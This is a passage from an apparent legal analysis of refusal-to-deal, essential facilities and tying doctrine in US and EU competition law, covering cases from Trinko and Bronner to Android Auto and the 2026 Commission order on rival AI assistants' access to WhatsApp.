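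The justices placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2 liability and distinguished it on the facts. Verizon had never chosen to deal with its rivals, so its reluctance to help them was weak evidence of its motives. The ski company had refused to sell at its own retail price, whereas Verizon had turned down a cost-based rate that regulators imposed. The ski company was also withholding tickets that it sold to the public, while Verizon's rivals wanted parts of its internal network that it had never marketed to anyone.

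*Trinko* strengthened the right to refuse to deal that the Court had recognized in *Colgate*. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) point out that the Court quoted *Colgate*'s statement of the right but left out the qualification that it applies only in the absence of a purpose to create or maintain a monopoly. The plaintiff had accused Verizon of having that purpose.

The Court said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to recognise or repudiate it. It reasoned that even if the doctrine were valid, it would serve no purpose where a rival can already get access, and the 1996 Act provided for access in detail. The Court took from the treatise that Areeda wrote with Herbert Hovenkamp the rule that an essential facilities claim should fail where a government agency has "effective power to compel sharing and to regulate its scope and terms".

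Under this reasoning, a monopolist that Congress has ordered to share may, oddly, face less antitrust risk than one that Congress has left alone. The reasoning is sensible when the regulator does its job, as in Verizon's case, where regulators had imposed penalties and demanded daily and weekly performance reports. The word "effective" leaves room to argue that an agency should not block a claim if its powers are incomplete or it has not used them.

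### How lower courts narrowed the exception

The Justice Department and FTC's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae*, filed in *Trinko*, proposed a general test under which a refusal would be unlawful only if it made no economic sense for the defendant apart from its harm to competition. The Supreme Court did not adopt this or any other general test, so the federal appeals courts had to work one out.

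Many courts settled on a stricter test. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Novell, which made the word processor WordPerfect, complained that Microsoft had withheld programming interfaces it needed to write software for Windows 95. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, agreed that the basic question was whether the refusal would be irrational without its anticompetitive effect. He also accepted that a firm can exclude a rival without losing money in the short run. He nevertheless required proof of a short-run loss, reasoning that if courts must err, they should err towards leaving firms independent. Novell lost because it could not show such a loss. Microsoft sold a competing word processor, so hindering WordPerfect could increase its profits immediately.

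The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, also found no duty to deal in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). Qualcomm licensed its mobile phone patents to phone makers but not to competing chipmakers. The court described *Aspen Skiing* as the "one, limited exception" to the rule against a duty to deal. To fit the exception, the plaintiff had to show that the defendant had ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, that its only conceivable purpose was to give up short-term gains for later profits from excluding competitors, and that it already sold the same product to similar customers. The court found that Qualcomm's policy did not fit, partly because licensing phone makers was more profitable than licensing chipmakers.

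Erik Hovenkamp argues that these requirements miss the refusals most likely to exclude rivals. Suppose a monopolist earns 100. If it let a rival use its facility, competition would lower prices, and the monopolist would earn 50 and the rival 30, before any access fee. The rival could pay at most 30, but the monopolist would need at least 50 to make up for its loss. It therefore refuses, and gives up no profit by doing so. Its only motive is to avoid competition, yet a court that requires a short-run loss will rule in its favor. The argument is sound, although it does not show that the court should order sharing, because the prospect of such an order might have discouraged the monopolist from building the facility.

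Some plaintiffs' claims have survived despite *Trinko*. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026), a set of slides by Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, cites two examples. In *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), the Seventh Circuit rejected Comcast's argument that duty-to-deal claims had "bit the dust". In *Duke Energy v. NTE* (2024), the Fourth Circuit revived a power company's suit after considering the defendant's conduct as a whole, instead of testing each act separately under the refusal-to-deal rules.

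The most detailed recent ruling concerns the Apple Watch. In 2017, AliveCor released software that checked for signs of an irregular heartbeat, using heart rate readings from Apple's workout mode. The next year, Apple switched that mode to a new algorithm and stopped sharing readings from the old one. After that, AliveCor's software no longer worked reliably. Apple launched its own heart rhythm feature at about the same time, and AliveCor presented internal Apple documents in which staff recognised that changes to the old algorithm could harm competing features.

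In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Apple in *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Friedland (2026). The court treated Apple's withholding of the data as a refusal to deal, and AliveCor did not argue that *Aspen Skiing* applied. AliveCor's essential facilities claim failed because Apple's own feature did not use the old readings but relied on different data, which Apple shared with outside developers. AliveCor objected that rivals could build only a worse product with the shared data. The court answered that the doctrine guarantees rivals access on equal terms, not access to whatever would make their products best.

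The ruling weakens the position of anyone who builds on another company's API, because the claim failed despite internal evidence of a wish to harm rivals. But it implies that a rival has a better case when the owner withholds an input that its own competing product uses. It also preserves the doctrine as a separate route to liability in the Ninth Circuit. The Network Law Review contrasts this with other courts, which require the end of a profitable course of dealing for the "sole" exception to apply.

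The outcome of a case can depend on how the plaintiff defines the market. In *Endure Industries v. Vizient*, also from January 2026, the supplier Endure made refusal-to-deal and essential facilities claims against Vizient, a group purchasing organisation, which negotiates purchases for many buyers. According to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First Quarter Update* (2026), the Fifth Circuit rejected the claims because Endure had defined its market too narrowly, leaving out sales made outside such organisations even though those were reasonable substitutes.

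The property-listing company CREXi did better against its rival CoStar by presenting its complaint as one about exclusive dealing. After the Ninth Circuit revived CREXi's claims, CoStar (2026) told the Supreme Court that the ruling let plaintiffs escape *Trinko* by calling a refusal to deal something else. CREXi denied that the Ninth Circuit had held that. Law360's *Supreme Court Won’t Consider Revival Of Antitrust Claims To Copyright Row* (2026) reported in March that the justices had declined to hear the appeal, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

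### Whether to revive the doctrine

The Justice Department concluded in a 2008 report that liability for refusing to deal with rivals should play no meaningful part in Section 2 enforcement, but the law professors Marina Lao, Spencer Weber Waller and Nikolas Guggenberger have defended forms of the essential facilities doctrine. Erik Hovenkamp focuses less on the doctrine and more on treating many refusals like ties, where the concern is that a firm will use its power in one market to gain power in another.

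Critics worry most that forced sharing will discourage investment. If a court can make a company share its best asset, the company may not create it, and rivals may wait for a court order instead of creating their own. Erik Hovenkamp replies that this concern is serious for only some refusals. Suppose a company launches expensive satellites and sells internet service through them. If rivals could use the satellites to sell internet service too, the company would lose the monopoly profits that pay for the launch. Hovenkamp calls the company's refusal to share a primary refusal and would leave it lawful unless another body of law, such as patent law or regulation, denied the owner the right to exclude.

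Now suppose the same company blocks other firms' internet telephone services from running over its satellites, so that customers have to use its own. The rivals built their services themselves and only need to connect them to the satellites. Ordering the company to allow this would leave its satellite monopoly intact. Hovenkamp calls such blocking a secondary refusal and would make it unlawful if it shut rivals out of a substantial part of the telephone market. By this definition, *Trinko* involved a primary refusal and *Novell* a secondary one.

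The reply does not fully remove the investment problem, since the company may have counted on telephone profits when it launched the satellites. But the company can still charge for satellite service, which often captures much of the same value, according to the single monopoly profit argument. A greater difficulty is telling the two kinds of refusal apart. AliveCor wrote its own detection software, which makes its case look secondary. Friedland nevertheless cited Hovenkamp's article against AliveCor, because Hovenkamp says the comparison with tying fails when a rival is really asking for help to build a product it could not build alone.

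Critics also doubt that judges can run a sharing arrangement. Richard Posner objects that the only effective remedy is an order to do business, so the court must supervise a commercial relationship indefinitely. Herbert Hovenkamp argues that only a legislature should decide to regulate a monopolist's prices. A witness at hearings for the Justice Department's report recalled that General Motors and the FTC had argued for 19 years over what "reasonable" terms meant.

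Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the FTC, answered at those hearings that the remedy is sometimes easy, for instance when the monopolist already licenses the product to firms that do not compete with it. The economist Steven Salop likewise suggested using market prices as a benchmark. This works well when the product has a retail price, as the tickets in *Aspen Skiing* did, but badly when the owner has never sold the service voluntarily, as was true of Verizon in *Trinko*. A price benchmark also cannot stop an owner from providing slow or unreliable access. The antitrust lawyer Douglas Melamed argued more broadly that a difficult remedy does not make the conduct lawful. A court can also award damages, which require no supervision, although it then has to estimate what the rival would have earned on fair terms.

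The same benchmarks also reduce the risk of collusion. If a court orders an owner to sell to rivals at the price it already charges everyone else, the two sides have little to negotiate. The risk is greater when they must agree on a new price, because they can choose an access fee that raises the rival's costs and keeps both firms' retail prices high.

Critics also argue that the doctrine is too vague to apply. Areeda called it less a doctrine than an "epithet", because it names an exception to the right to keep one's creations without defining that exception. In a 1999 article, Lipsky and Sidak note that essentiality is a matter of degree, since losing access may only inconvenience one rival but ruin another. They would confine the doctrine to shared facilities with spare capacity and exclude intellectual property. In a co-written paper, the economist Suzanne Scotchmer concedes that the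 doctrine is "famously disreputable" but partly blames the courts. Since the 1990s, judges have tried to decide cases on other grounds, so they have never developed the limits that the critics say are missing.

The remaining disagreement is about the role of courts. Posner thinks that when Congress leaves a natural monopoly unregulated, an antitrust court should not regulate it instead. Salop thinks a court should occasionally step in when an industry that ought to have a regulator lacks one by historical accident. Posner's view mostly prevails in current law. Erik Hovenkamp's distinction is the more promising basis for reform, because it directly addresses the investment objection and limits intervention mainly to cases where the rival brings its own product.

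### A payment network and a rival's AI agent

Suppose one company owns the only practical network through which AI agents can pay online shops, and also sells its own shopping agent. For two years, a rival's agent has used the network at the standard fee of 30 cents a payment. The owner then cuts off the rival's agent, citing a risk of fraud, while its own agent keeps using the network.

To prove that a monopolist controls the facility, the rival would first have to define the market. The owner would argue that agents could use bank transfers or ordinary card payments instead. After *Endure*, the rival could not exclude these from the market without evidence that shops reject them or that agents cannot use them reliably, such as records of failed payments and testimony from shops. If the network is the only practical way for agents to pay, the rival should succeed on this element.

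The rival should also be able to show that it could not reasonably build its own network. It could show the cost of writing the software, signing up banks and persuading thousands of shops to accept a new network, and compare that with the revenue its agent could expect. Evidence that other companies had tried and failed would help its case.

Denial looks easy to prove because the owner has cut the agent off completely. It would be harder to prove if the owner still let the agent fill a shopping basket and send its user to a page to approve the payment by hand. The owner would argue that the agent has access and that the law does not guarantee the most profitable kind. The rival's best answer would be that the owner's own agent pays without this step. That distinguishes the case from *AliveCor*, where Apple's feature did not use the data in dispute.

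Feasibility would be the hardest of the four elements. Two years of successful payments show that the connection works, but the owner would argue that the rival's agent makes unauthorised purchases or is easy for criminals to manipulate. The court would look at fraud rates for both agents, the security tests the owner applied to each, and the owner's internal messages about why it acted. If the rival's agent had the higher fraud rate, the rival would probably lose on this element. If the rates were similar and the messages were about market share, a jury could decide that the security concern was a pretext.

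Even if the rival proved all four elements, its claim would probably fail in courts that recognise only the *Aspen Skiing* exception. The rival can show a voluntary course of dealing, and the standard fee is evidence that the owner sells the same service to others. But it probably cannot show that the owner took a short-run loss. Suppose the rival's agent made 900,000 payments a month, worth $270,000 in fees to the owner. After the cut-off, a third of those purchases move to the owner's agent, which earns $2 on each, or $600,000. The owner is $330,000 a month better off from the start, so it has not made the short-run sacrifice that *Novell* requires.

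The rival would have a better chance in the Ninth Circuit, where an essential facilities claim does not require proof that the owner sacrificed profit. The result would probably depend on the fraud evidence. But if a financial regulator had effective power to order access and set its terms, the claim would probably fail there too, because the owner could argue under *Trinko* that the rival should take its complaint to the regulator.

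## The duty to open a platform in European law

In most American courts, the owner of a payment network can cut off a rival's AI agent if doing so is more profitable from the first day. European law does not require the rival to prove that the owner gave up profit. For more than 25 years, European courts mainly asked whether the rival could do business without the facility. In February 2025, they dropped that question for platforms that a dominant firm built for others to use. The European Commission relied on this change in June 2026, when it made Meta readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp.

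### The newspaper delivery case

The older rule comes from a dispute in Austria. Mediaprint published two daily newspapers that together had 46.8% of national circulation. It also ran the country's only nationwide network for delivering papers to subscribers' homes early in the morning. Oscar Bronner's company published *Der Standard*, which had 3.6% of circulation. Bronner asked Mediaprint to deliver it too, for a reasonable fee, and Mediaprint refused. An Austrian court asked the European Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether the refusal was an abuse of dominance.

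In *Oscar Bronner* (1998), the European Court of Justice answered that it was not. Bronner would have had to meet three conditions, which lawyers now call the Bronner test:

1. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks for access. Losing some sales is not enough. Bronner would have had to show that *Der Standard* could not go on competing in the daily newspaper market.
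2. The owner has no objective justification. Mediaprint said that its network could not carry every Austrian newspaper. The Court did not have to decide whether that was true, because Bronner's case failed on the next condition.
3. Access is indispensable, which means that the rival has no actual or potential substitute. *Der Standard* could reach readers by post and through shops and kiosks. Bronner objected that the post came late in the morning, but the Court held that a substitute counts even if it is less advantageous.

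Bronner also argued that *Der Standard* had too few subscribers to pay for its own delivery network. The Court rejected this argument because a rival must show that a new network would not pay even for newspapers with a circulation like that of the papers the existing network delivers. If a nationwide network costs €12 million a year, however many papers it carries, a newspaper with 40,000 subscribers would have to spend €300 on each, while one with 600,000 would spend €20. If the existing network delivers papers of the larger size, the smaller newspaper would have to show that a new network would not pay even at €20 per subscriber.

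The test is therefore hard on small firms. This is deliberate, because if Bronner could have used Mediaprint's network whenever building its own was too expensive, neither company would have had much reason to build one. Both *Bronner* and the American *MCI* case consider whether a rival could duplicate the facility, but under *Bronner* an inferior substitute more readily defeats a claim for access. An AI assistant that loses access to a messaging service usually still has its own app and website, which correspond to the post and kiosks in *Bronner*. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, a study of the later case law, notes that digital platforms are rarely indispensable in this sense because some alternative usually exists.

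### Unfair terms and public money

The Court later exempted several kinds of case from the Bronner test. The largest group involves owners that let rivals in but treat them badly. In *Slovak Telekom*, a telephone company gave competitors access to its network on unfair terms. In *Google Shopping*, Google listed competing price-comparison services in its search results but gave its own service better treatment. The Court did not require proof of indispensability in either case. It reasoned that correcting the terms of access an owner has already granted restricts the owner's freedom less than forcing it to admit a rival.

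This distinction is awkward because the Bronner test then protects an owner that refuses all access but not one that provides poor access. A claim against an AI developer that slows down its rivals' API requests could therefore be easier to prove than a claim against one that never sold API access.

Another exception covers publicly funded infrastructure that the dominant firm does not own. In *Lithuanian Railways*, a railway company tore up a stretch of track that it managed but did not own. Forcing such a company to keep the track usable does little to discourage private investment, because the company did not pay for the track.

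The limits of this exception are still uncertain. In *BEH gas*, which concerns a Bulgarian pipeline, Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the Court, advised in April 2026 that the Bronner test could still apply even though public funds had financed the pipeline. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that the duty to give access in *BEH gas* fell on another firm. The Commission's appeal was still pending in November 2026. The Court does not have to follow Medina's advice, but if it does, public funding alone will not be enough to avoid the test.

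### Android Auto

Neither exception helps a firm that a private platform turns away completely. The Court dealt with that situation in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for showing smartphone apps on a car's dashboard screen. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Outside developers use Google's templates to adapt their apps to the system, and Google replied that it had templates only for media and messaging apps. Google's own navigation apps, Google Maps and Waze, ran on Android Auto although they were not media or messaging apps.

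Google offered to add Enel's charging stations to Google Maps instead, but Enel wanted its own app on the screen. In April 2021 the Italian competition authority (AGCM) fined Google more than €102 million. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google's main defence was that JuicePass did not need Android Auto, since use of the app was growing without it. Under the Bronner test, this would have been a strong defence.

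Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled in February 2025. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), describes a new test for platforms. A court must first ask whether the dominant firm developed the platform solely for its own business or also for other firms to use. If the firm intended others to use it, refusing a rival access can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable, as long as access would make the rival's app more attractive to consumers. If the firm has already let others in, that is evidence of its intention.

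The authority must then show that the refusal could hinder competition, but not that the rival shrank. JuicePass gained users without Android Auto, but it might have gained more with it. How much harm is enough remains unclear. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* criticises the Court for giving little weight to a rival's ability to make up for lost access, which is often considerable when other platforms are available.

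The reasons for relaxing the test resemble those in the cases on unfair terms. A firm that builds a platform for outside developers has already chosen to deal with them, so an order to admit one more does not fundamentally change its business. But the comparison is imperfect because Slovak Telekom was already supplying the rivals that complained about its terms, while Google had never admitted JuicePass to its platform.

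If no template exists for a type of app, the dominant firm may still refuse access if building one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible for other reasons. The lack of a template does not by itself justify a refusal. The firm must first put forward its justification, and the authority must then show why it fails.

Without such a justification, the firm must build the template within a reasonable time. *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, calls this a positive obligation because Google had to create something that did not exist. Google may charge an appropriate fee, which should take account of the developer's needs, the actual cost of the work and Google's right to benefit from it.

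The Council of State confirmed the abuse in October 2025. It found Google's justifications unconvincing, and an internal document suggested that Google had kept JuicePass out as a matter of policy, not for security. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* notes that JuicePass was missing from Android Auto throughout 2020 and early 2021, when electric car sales were growing strongly. But the court sent the fine back for recalculation. Google had released a suitable template on 5 April 2021, so the abuse ended about three weeks earlier than the authority had assumed. The authority had also not explained its estimate of the relevant sales. AGCM's *Bollettino Settimanale* (2025) set a deadline of 31 July 2026 for fixing a new amount.

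*Android Auto* favors rivals much more than *AliveCor*, the American ruling on the Apple Watch. In *AliveCor*, the Ninth Circuit held that a rival is not entitled to whatever would make its product best. Under *Android Auto*, a dominant platform in Europe may have to provide something because it makes a rival's app more attractive, even if the platform must first develop it.

The difference would matter if the company that owned the only practical payment network for AI agents cut off a rival's agent after two years. In Europe, the rival would still have to prove that the owner was dominant and that the cut-off could harm competition. But it would not have to prove that it had no substitute, because the owner had built the network for others to use. It also would not matter that the owner started earning more as soon as it cut off the rival. The owner's best defence would be the risk of fraud,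 but it would have to explain why spending limits or extra checks could not control that risk. The Italian authority rejected Google's safety argument partly because Google could have managed any risk from JuicePass.

### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rival assistants

The first case to test the new rule on AI concerns the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets companies connect their systems to WhatsApp and exchange messages with its users. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. According to Schrepel, who quotes the Commission's decision at length, the assistant Luzia launched on WhatsApp in April 2023. Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed in late 2024, and Perplexity in April 2025. People could message these assistants in the app where they messaged their friends. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies to users' questions.

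On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its WhatsApp terms to bar general-purpose AI assistants. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. Other businesses, such as online travel agents, could still use WhatsApp's API. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, became the only general-purpose one on the service.

Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 over the integration of Meta AI into WhatsApp, which raises a separate question of tying. On 22 December, it ordered Meta, in an interim decision, to keep WhatsApp open to rival assistants in Italy (AGCM, 2025). According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the authority had warned that developers would not get a second chance to train their models at this stage of the market, and that Meta alone had access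 to an enormous number of users.

The Commission had opened its own investigation on 4 December. On 9 February 2026, it told Meta that it intended to order access while it investigated. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* reported that the plan left out Italy to avoid duplicating the Italian case. Meta responded on 4 March by lifting the ban and charging the assistants for each message instead. According to Schrepel, the fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323, depending on the recipient's country.

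A few cents per message may sound modest, but assistants send a lot of messages. If an assistant has a million users and sends each of them 100 replies a month, it sends 100 million messages:

| | Lowest fee | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | €0.0490 | €0.1323 |
| Per user per month | €4.90 | €13.23 |
| All users per month | €4.9 million | €13.23 million |
| All users per year | €58.8 million | about €158.8 million |

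Most people use assistants without paying. If a subscription costs €20 a month, about a quarter of all users would have to subscribe to cover Meta's charge at the lowest fee, and about two thirds at the highest. The developer would still have to pay for inference. The same fee would matter little to an airline that sends each customer one booking confirmation. It wouldn't burden Meta AI either, since any fee it paid to WhatsApp would stay within Meta. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, therefore had good grounds for treating the fee as a continuation of the ban. She called the fee "not economically sustainable" for competitors in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026).

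### The order of 9 June 2026

Interim measures are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. To impose them, the Commission must show that, at first sight, there is an infringement and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. Before June 2026 it had used this power only once under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In that case, it took the view that gradual changes in a market, not just sudden harm, can be irreparable.

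The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the Commission found, at first sight, that Meta had dominated consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023 and had abused that dominance, first through the ban and then through the fee. The Commission also found the case urgent because small firms and newcomers could still challenge the large companies in AI assistants but might lose that chance before the investigation ended.

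Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies. The order lasts until the Commission's final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

The choice of legal test probably decided the outcome. Under the Bronner test, most rivals would have struggled to show that they could not compete without WhatsApp, since Meta could have pointed to their assistants' own apps and websites. The Commission instead followed *Android Auto*. It held that Meta had developed the API for third parties and had kept it open to them from May 2022 until the ban, so "access does not need to be indispensable". It then asked whether Meta's conduct departed from normal competition and could exclude rivals. It treated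 the later fee as equivalent to a refusal of access.

The Commission also rejected the argument that forced access would discourage investment. It found that Meta had "already made the business and investment decision to grant access" when it opened the API. Because Meta had done so voluntarily, it could not later claim that the same access would weaken its incentive to invest. This goes further than *Android Auto*, where the Court only gave the argument less weight.

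The claim would probably have failed in an American court that follows *Novell*. Meta had not charged for the assistants' replies in the months before the ban, so it gave up no fees by banning them, and the rivals would have had to show that Meta had taken some other short-run loss. Under *Android Auto*, the rivals' earlier access helped their claim even without such fees.

Schrepel examined 108 Commission decisions and EU court judgments on access, covering 73 cases since 1974, and found that two features of the order were new. One is the role of past access. When dominant firms stopped supplying a customer, the Commission had often treated the earlier supply as one fact to weigh under the refusal-to-supply rules. In a case about watch repairs, it held that earlier supply was not enough by itself. In the WhatsApp case, earlier supply helped determine which test applied. Schrepel also found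 no other Commission decision that cites *Android Auto*.

The second new feature is that access must be free, which the Commission had never before ordered under Article 102. In *Android Auto*, the Court expressly allowed an appropriate fee. The Commission can answer that an interim order preserves the existing situation, and that Meta itself had charged nothing. These reasons justify free access during the investigation, but not a duty to carry rivals' messages for free indefinitely. The decision leaves open what fee would be lawful.

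### Meta's objections and its appeal

The full decision became public on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that Meta had argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the exclusion and that the fee restored access. The Commission rejected all three arguments. Ribera had said in June that the order required no new engineering, because Meta only had to return to what it had been doing until January.

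Meta's public objection was mainly about who benefits. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The objection is partly fair, because the Commission justified the order by the need to protect smaller firms and newcomers, yet the order covers every general-purpose assistant, including Microsoft's. An order limited to small developers would have matched that justification more closely. However, it would have changed the earlier terms instead of restoring them, since Meta had let OpenAI and Microsoft send replies for free before the ban.

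In August 2026, Meta challenged the order before the General Court, the EU court that first reviews Commission decisions. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, confirmed the filing. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) described it as a test of the Commission's rarely used power. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order.

Steptoe, another law firm, expects Meta to dispute the urgency and the risk of irreparable harm. A similar challenge succeeded against the interim measures that the Commission imposed on the data company IMS Health in 2001. The court suspended them within months because the legal reasoning was seriously open to doubt and the harm was not irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew them. The Commission's reasoning against Meta is also new, but a recent judgment of the Court of Justice supports it. Meta may do better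 by arguing that rivals with their own apps could recover from a temporary exclusion, or that a moderate fee would have prevented the harm.

Even if the order survives, the Commission must still prove the abuse to the full standard in the main case, because it made all its findings on a first look at the evidence. Steptoe, writing before the full decision appeared, predicted that the main case would depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable. The Commission's published reasoning suggests that it will not try to prove that access is indispensable. If the EU courts disagree with the Commission's reading of *Android Auto*, the case against Meta will become much harder to prove.

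### Whether the rule discourages open platforms

If opening a platform makes it hard to close again, some firms may never open theirs. Suppose a company plans the first three years of a new platform. In each of the first two years, it will earn €10 million if outside developers can use the platform and €4 million if they cannot. In the third year, it will launch a product that competes with the developers' products, and it will earn €30 million if it shuts them out and €12 million if it does not.

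| Plan | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then close | €20 million | €30 million | €50 million |
| Stay open | €20 million | €12 million | €32 million |
| Never open | €8 million | €30 million | €38 million |

A company free to choose will open the platform and then close it. If the law forbids closing it, the company's best plan is never to open, and developers lose even the two years of access they would have had. But suppose shutting developers out is worth only €20 million in the third year. Never opening then brings in €28 million, less than the €32 million from staying open, so the company opens the platform and the law prevents it from closing it later.

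Many digital platforms probably resemble the second case, because they are worth little without other firms' products. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* doubts that anyone would now build a platform without relying on third parties. It criticizes the Court on this ground, because the Bronner test will then hardly ever protect a digital platform. But this reliance also weakens the worry about investment, because a company that needs outside developers will let them in whatever the law later requires. The same study points out that the first iPhone ran no outside apps and that Amazon let other sellers onto its site only years after its launch. Under the present rule, a company that starts closed in this way might wait longer before opening.

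Opening its platform only in part did not protect Google, which limited Android Auto to a few types of app and still lost. Charging from the beginning looks safer, because the Commission restored the terms that Meta had offered before the ban, and those terms were free. A company that offers its API for free at first now risks having to keep it free during an investigation that could last three years.

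The price of access may therefore matter more than the duty to give it. If the company in the example could charge developers a total of €8 million in the third year, staying open would bring in €40 million, more than the €38 million from never opening. A fee also has to be low enough for rivals to survive, and Meta's was probably too high for that. In *Android Auto*, the Court listed what a fee should reflect but gave no formula. Its list concerned the cost of building a new connection. WhatsApp's connection already exists, so the Commission will have to work out what Meta may charge for letting others use it.

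## Rules against tying one product to another

The interim orders against Meta protected assistants that it had shut out of WhatsApp. But Italy's competition authority had opened its investigation because Meta had put its own assistant inside the app and users could not remove it. Rivals could challenge that as tying even if WhatsApp admitted them all, and they could win without showing that Meta had refused to deal with anybody.

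### What a plaintiff must prove

American judges often explain tying with a grocer who sells flour only to people who also buy sugar. Lawyers call the flour the tying product and the sugar the tied product. The plaintiff must prove four things:

1. Flour and sugar are separate products.
2. The grocer has market power over flour. If a dozen nearby shops sell flour by itself, nobody has to accept the condition.
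3. The grocer uses that power to coerce customers into taking sugar that they did not want or would rather have bought elsewhere.
4. The tie affects a substantial volume of trade in sugar.

American courts judge many ties under the rule of reason, but a plaintiff who proves all four elements can ask the court to hold the tie illegal per se, without studying its actual effect on competition. A plaintiff who cannot prove enough market power in flour must show that the tie actually harmed competition in sugar.

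The European test is similar. According to *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics that warns against early intervention in AI markets, an authority must show that the products are distinct, that the firm dominates the market for the tying product, that customers have no genuine option to get that product without the tied one, and that the tie can exclude competitors.

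### The hospital and the anesthesiologist

The American test took its present form in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984). Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist, applied in 1977 to work at East Jefferson Hospital, near New Orleans. The hospital turned him down because it used only one firm, Roux & Associates, for anesthesia. Hyde argued that this was tying, because anyone who had surgery there had to use an anesthesiologist from Roux.

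The hospital replied that it sold a single package, because surgery and anesthesia go together. The Court held that whether they are one product or two depends on demand, not on how the two work together. They are two products if enough people want anesthesia separately for it to be efficient to sell it that way. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anesthesiologist, the hospital billed for anesthesia separately, and many other hospitals let patients choose, so Hyde won on this point.

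Hyde lost on market power. About 70% of the parish's patients went to hospitals other than East Jefferson. The appeals court had still found market power, because insured patients pay little attention to price and few patients can judge the quality of medical care. The Supreme Court accepted that these facts might let a hospital charge more, but not that they let it force patients to accept an anesthesiologist they didn't want. A patient who preferred Hyde could have surgery at another hospital. Hyde also failed to show actual harm to competition, since hiring him would have given patients at East Jefferson a choice of five doctors instead of four.

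All nine justices agreed on the result, but only five kept the rule that some ties are illegal per se, and the other four wanted to abandon it. Justice O'Connor pointed out that courts have to investigate market power in every tying case, so the rule saves them little work and may lead them to condemn ties that benefit customers. She would also have required a substantial threat that the seller would gain power over the tied product.

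### Exclusive dealing, defaults and refusals

Several other practices look like tying but require different proof:

| Practice | An AI example | What usually decides an American case |
|---|---|---|
| Tying | An office suite comes only with its maker's assistant | Power over the suite and coercion of its buyers |
| Exclusive dealing | A phone maker agrees to build in only one developer's assistant | How much of the market is closed to other developers |
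| Default setting | A phone opens one assistant unless the user picks another | How the firm secured the default and how easily users can change it |
| Refusal to deal | A messaging service blocks rival assistants | Past dealings and a sacrifice of profit |

One arrangement can raise more than one of these issues. East Jefferson's demand on its patients was the alleged tie, while its promise to Roux was exclusive dealing. That promise would have been unlawful only if it closed too much of the market to other anesthesiologists, which Hyde did not try to prove. American courts usually look for roughly 40% or 50% of the market to be closed off.

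Plaintiffs have good reason to prefer a tying claim to a refusal-to-deal claim, because a tying claim does not require proof of past dealings or a sacrifice of profit. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes how the FTC's claim over Facebook's refusal to connect rivals' apps failed partly because Facebook had never dealt with some of those rivals. But a seller does not create a tie merely by offering a narrow range of products. The Supreme Court gave the example of a grocer who stocks four brands of cookies and declines to add a fifth. A tying question arises only if customers must buy an unwanted brand to get other food they need and cannot easily find elsewhere.

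### Microsoft's browser

In the 1990s, Microsoft's Windows had about 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. Netscape's browser, Navigator, threatened that position by offering developers another platform for their software, so Microsoft pushed its own browser, Internet Explorer.

The trial judge found that Microsoft had monopolized operating systems, tried to monopolize browsers and illegally tied its browser to Windows. According to *Microsoft after Fifteen Years* (2016), the appeals court in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) upheld the finding on operating systems, reversed the finding on attempted monopolization of browsers and sent the tying claim back to be reconsidered. The attempted monopolization claim failed because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown that entry barriers protected it.

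On the monopolization claim, the court assessed each of Microsoft's acts separately. The government first had to show that an act harmed competition. If Microsoft then offered a justification, the government had to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed it.

| What Microsoft did | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barred PC makers from removing its browser's icon or promoting rival browsers during a new computer's first start-up | Unlawful | It blocked one of the two cheapest ways to distribute a browser |
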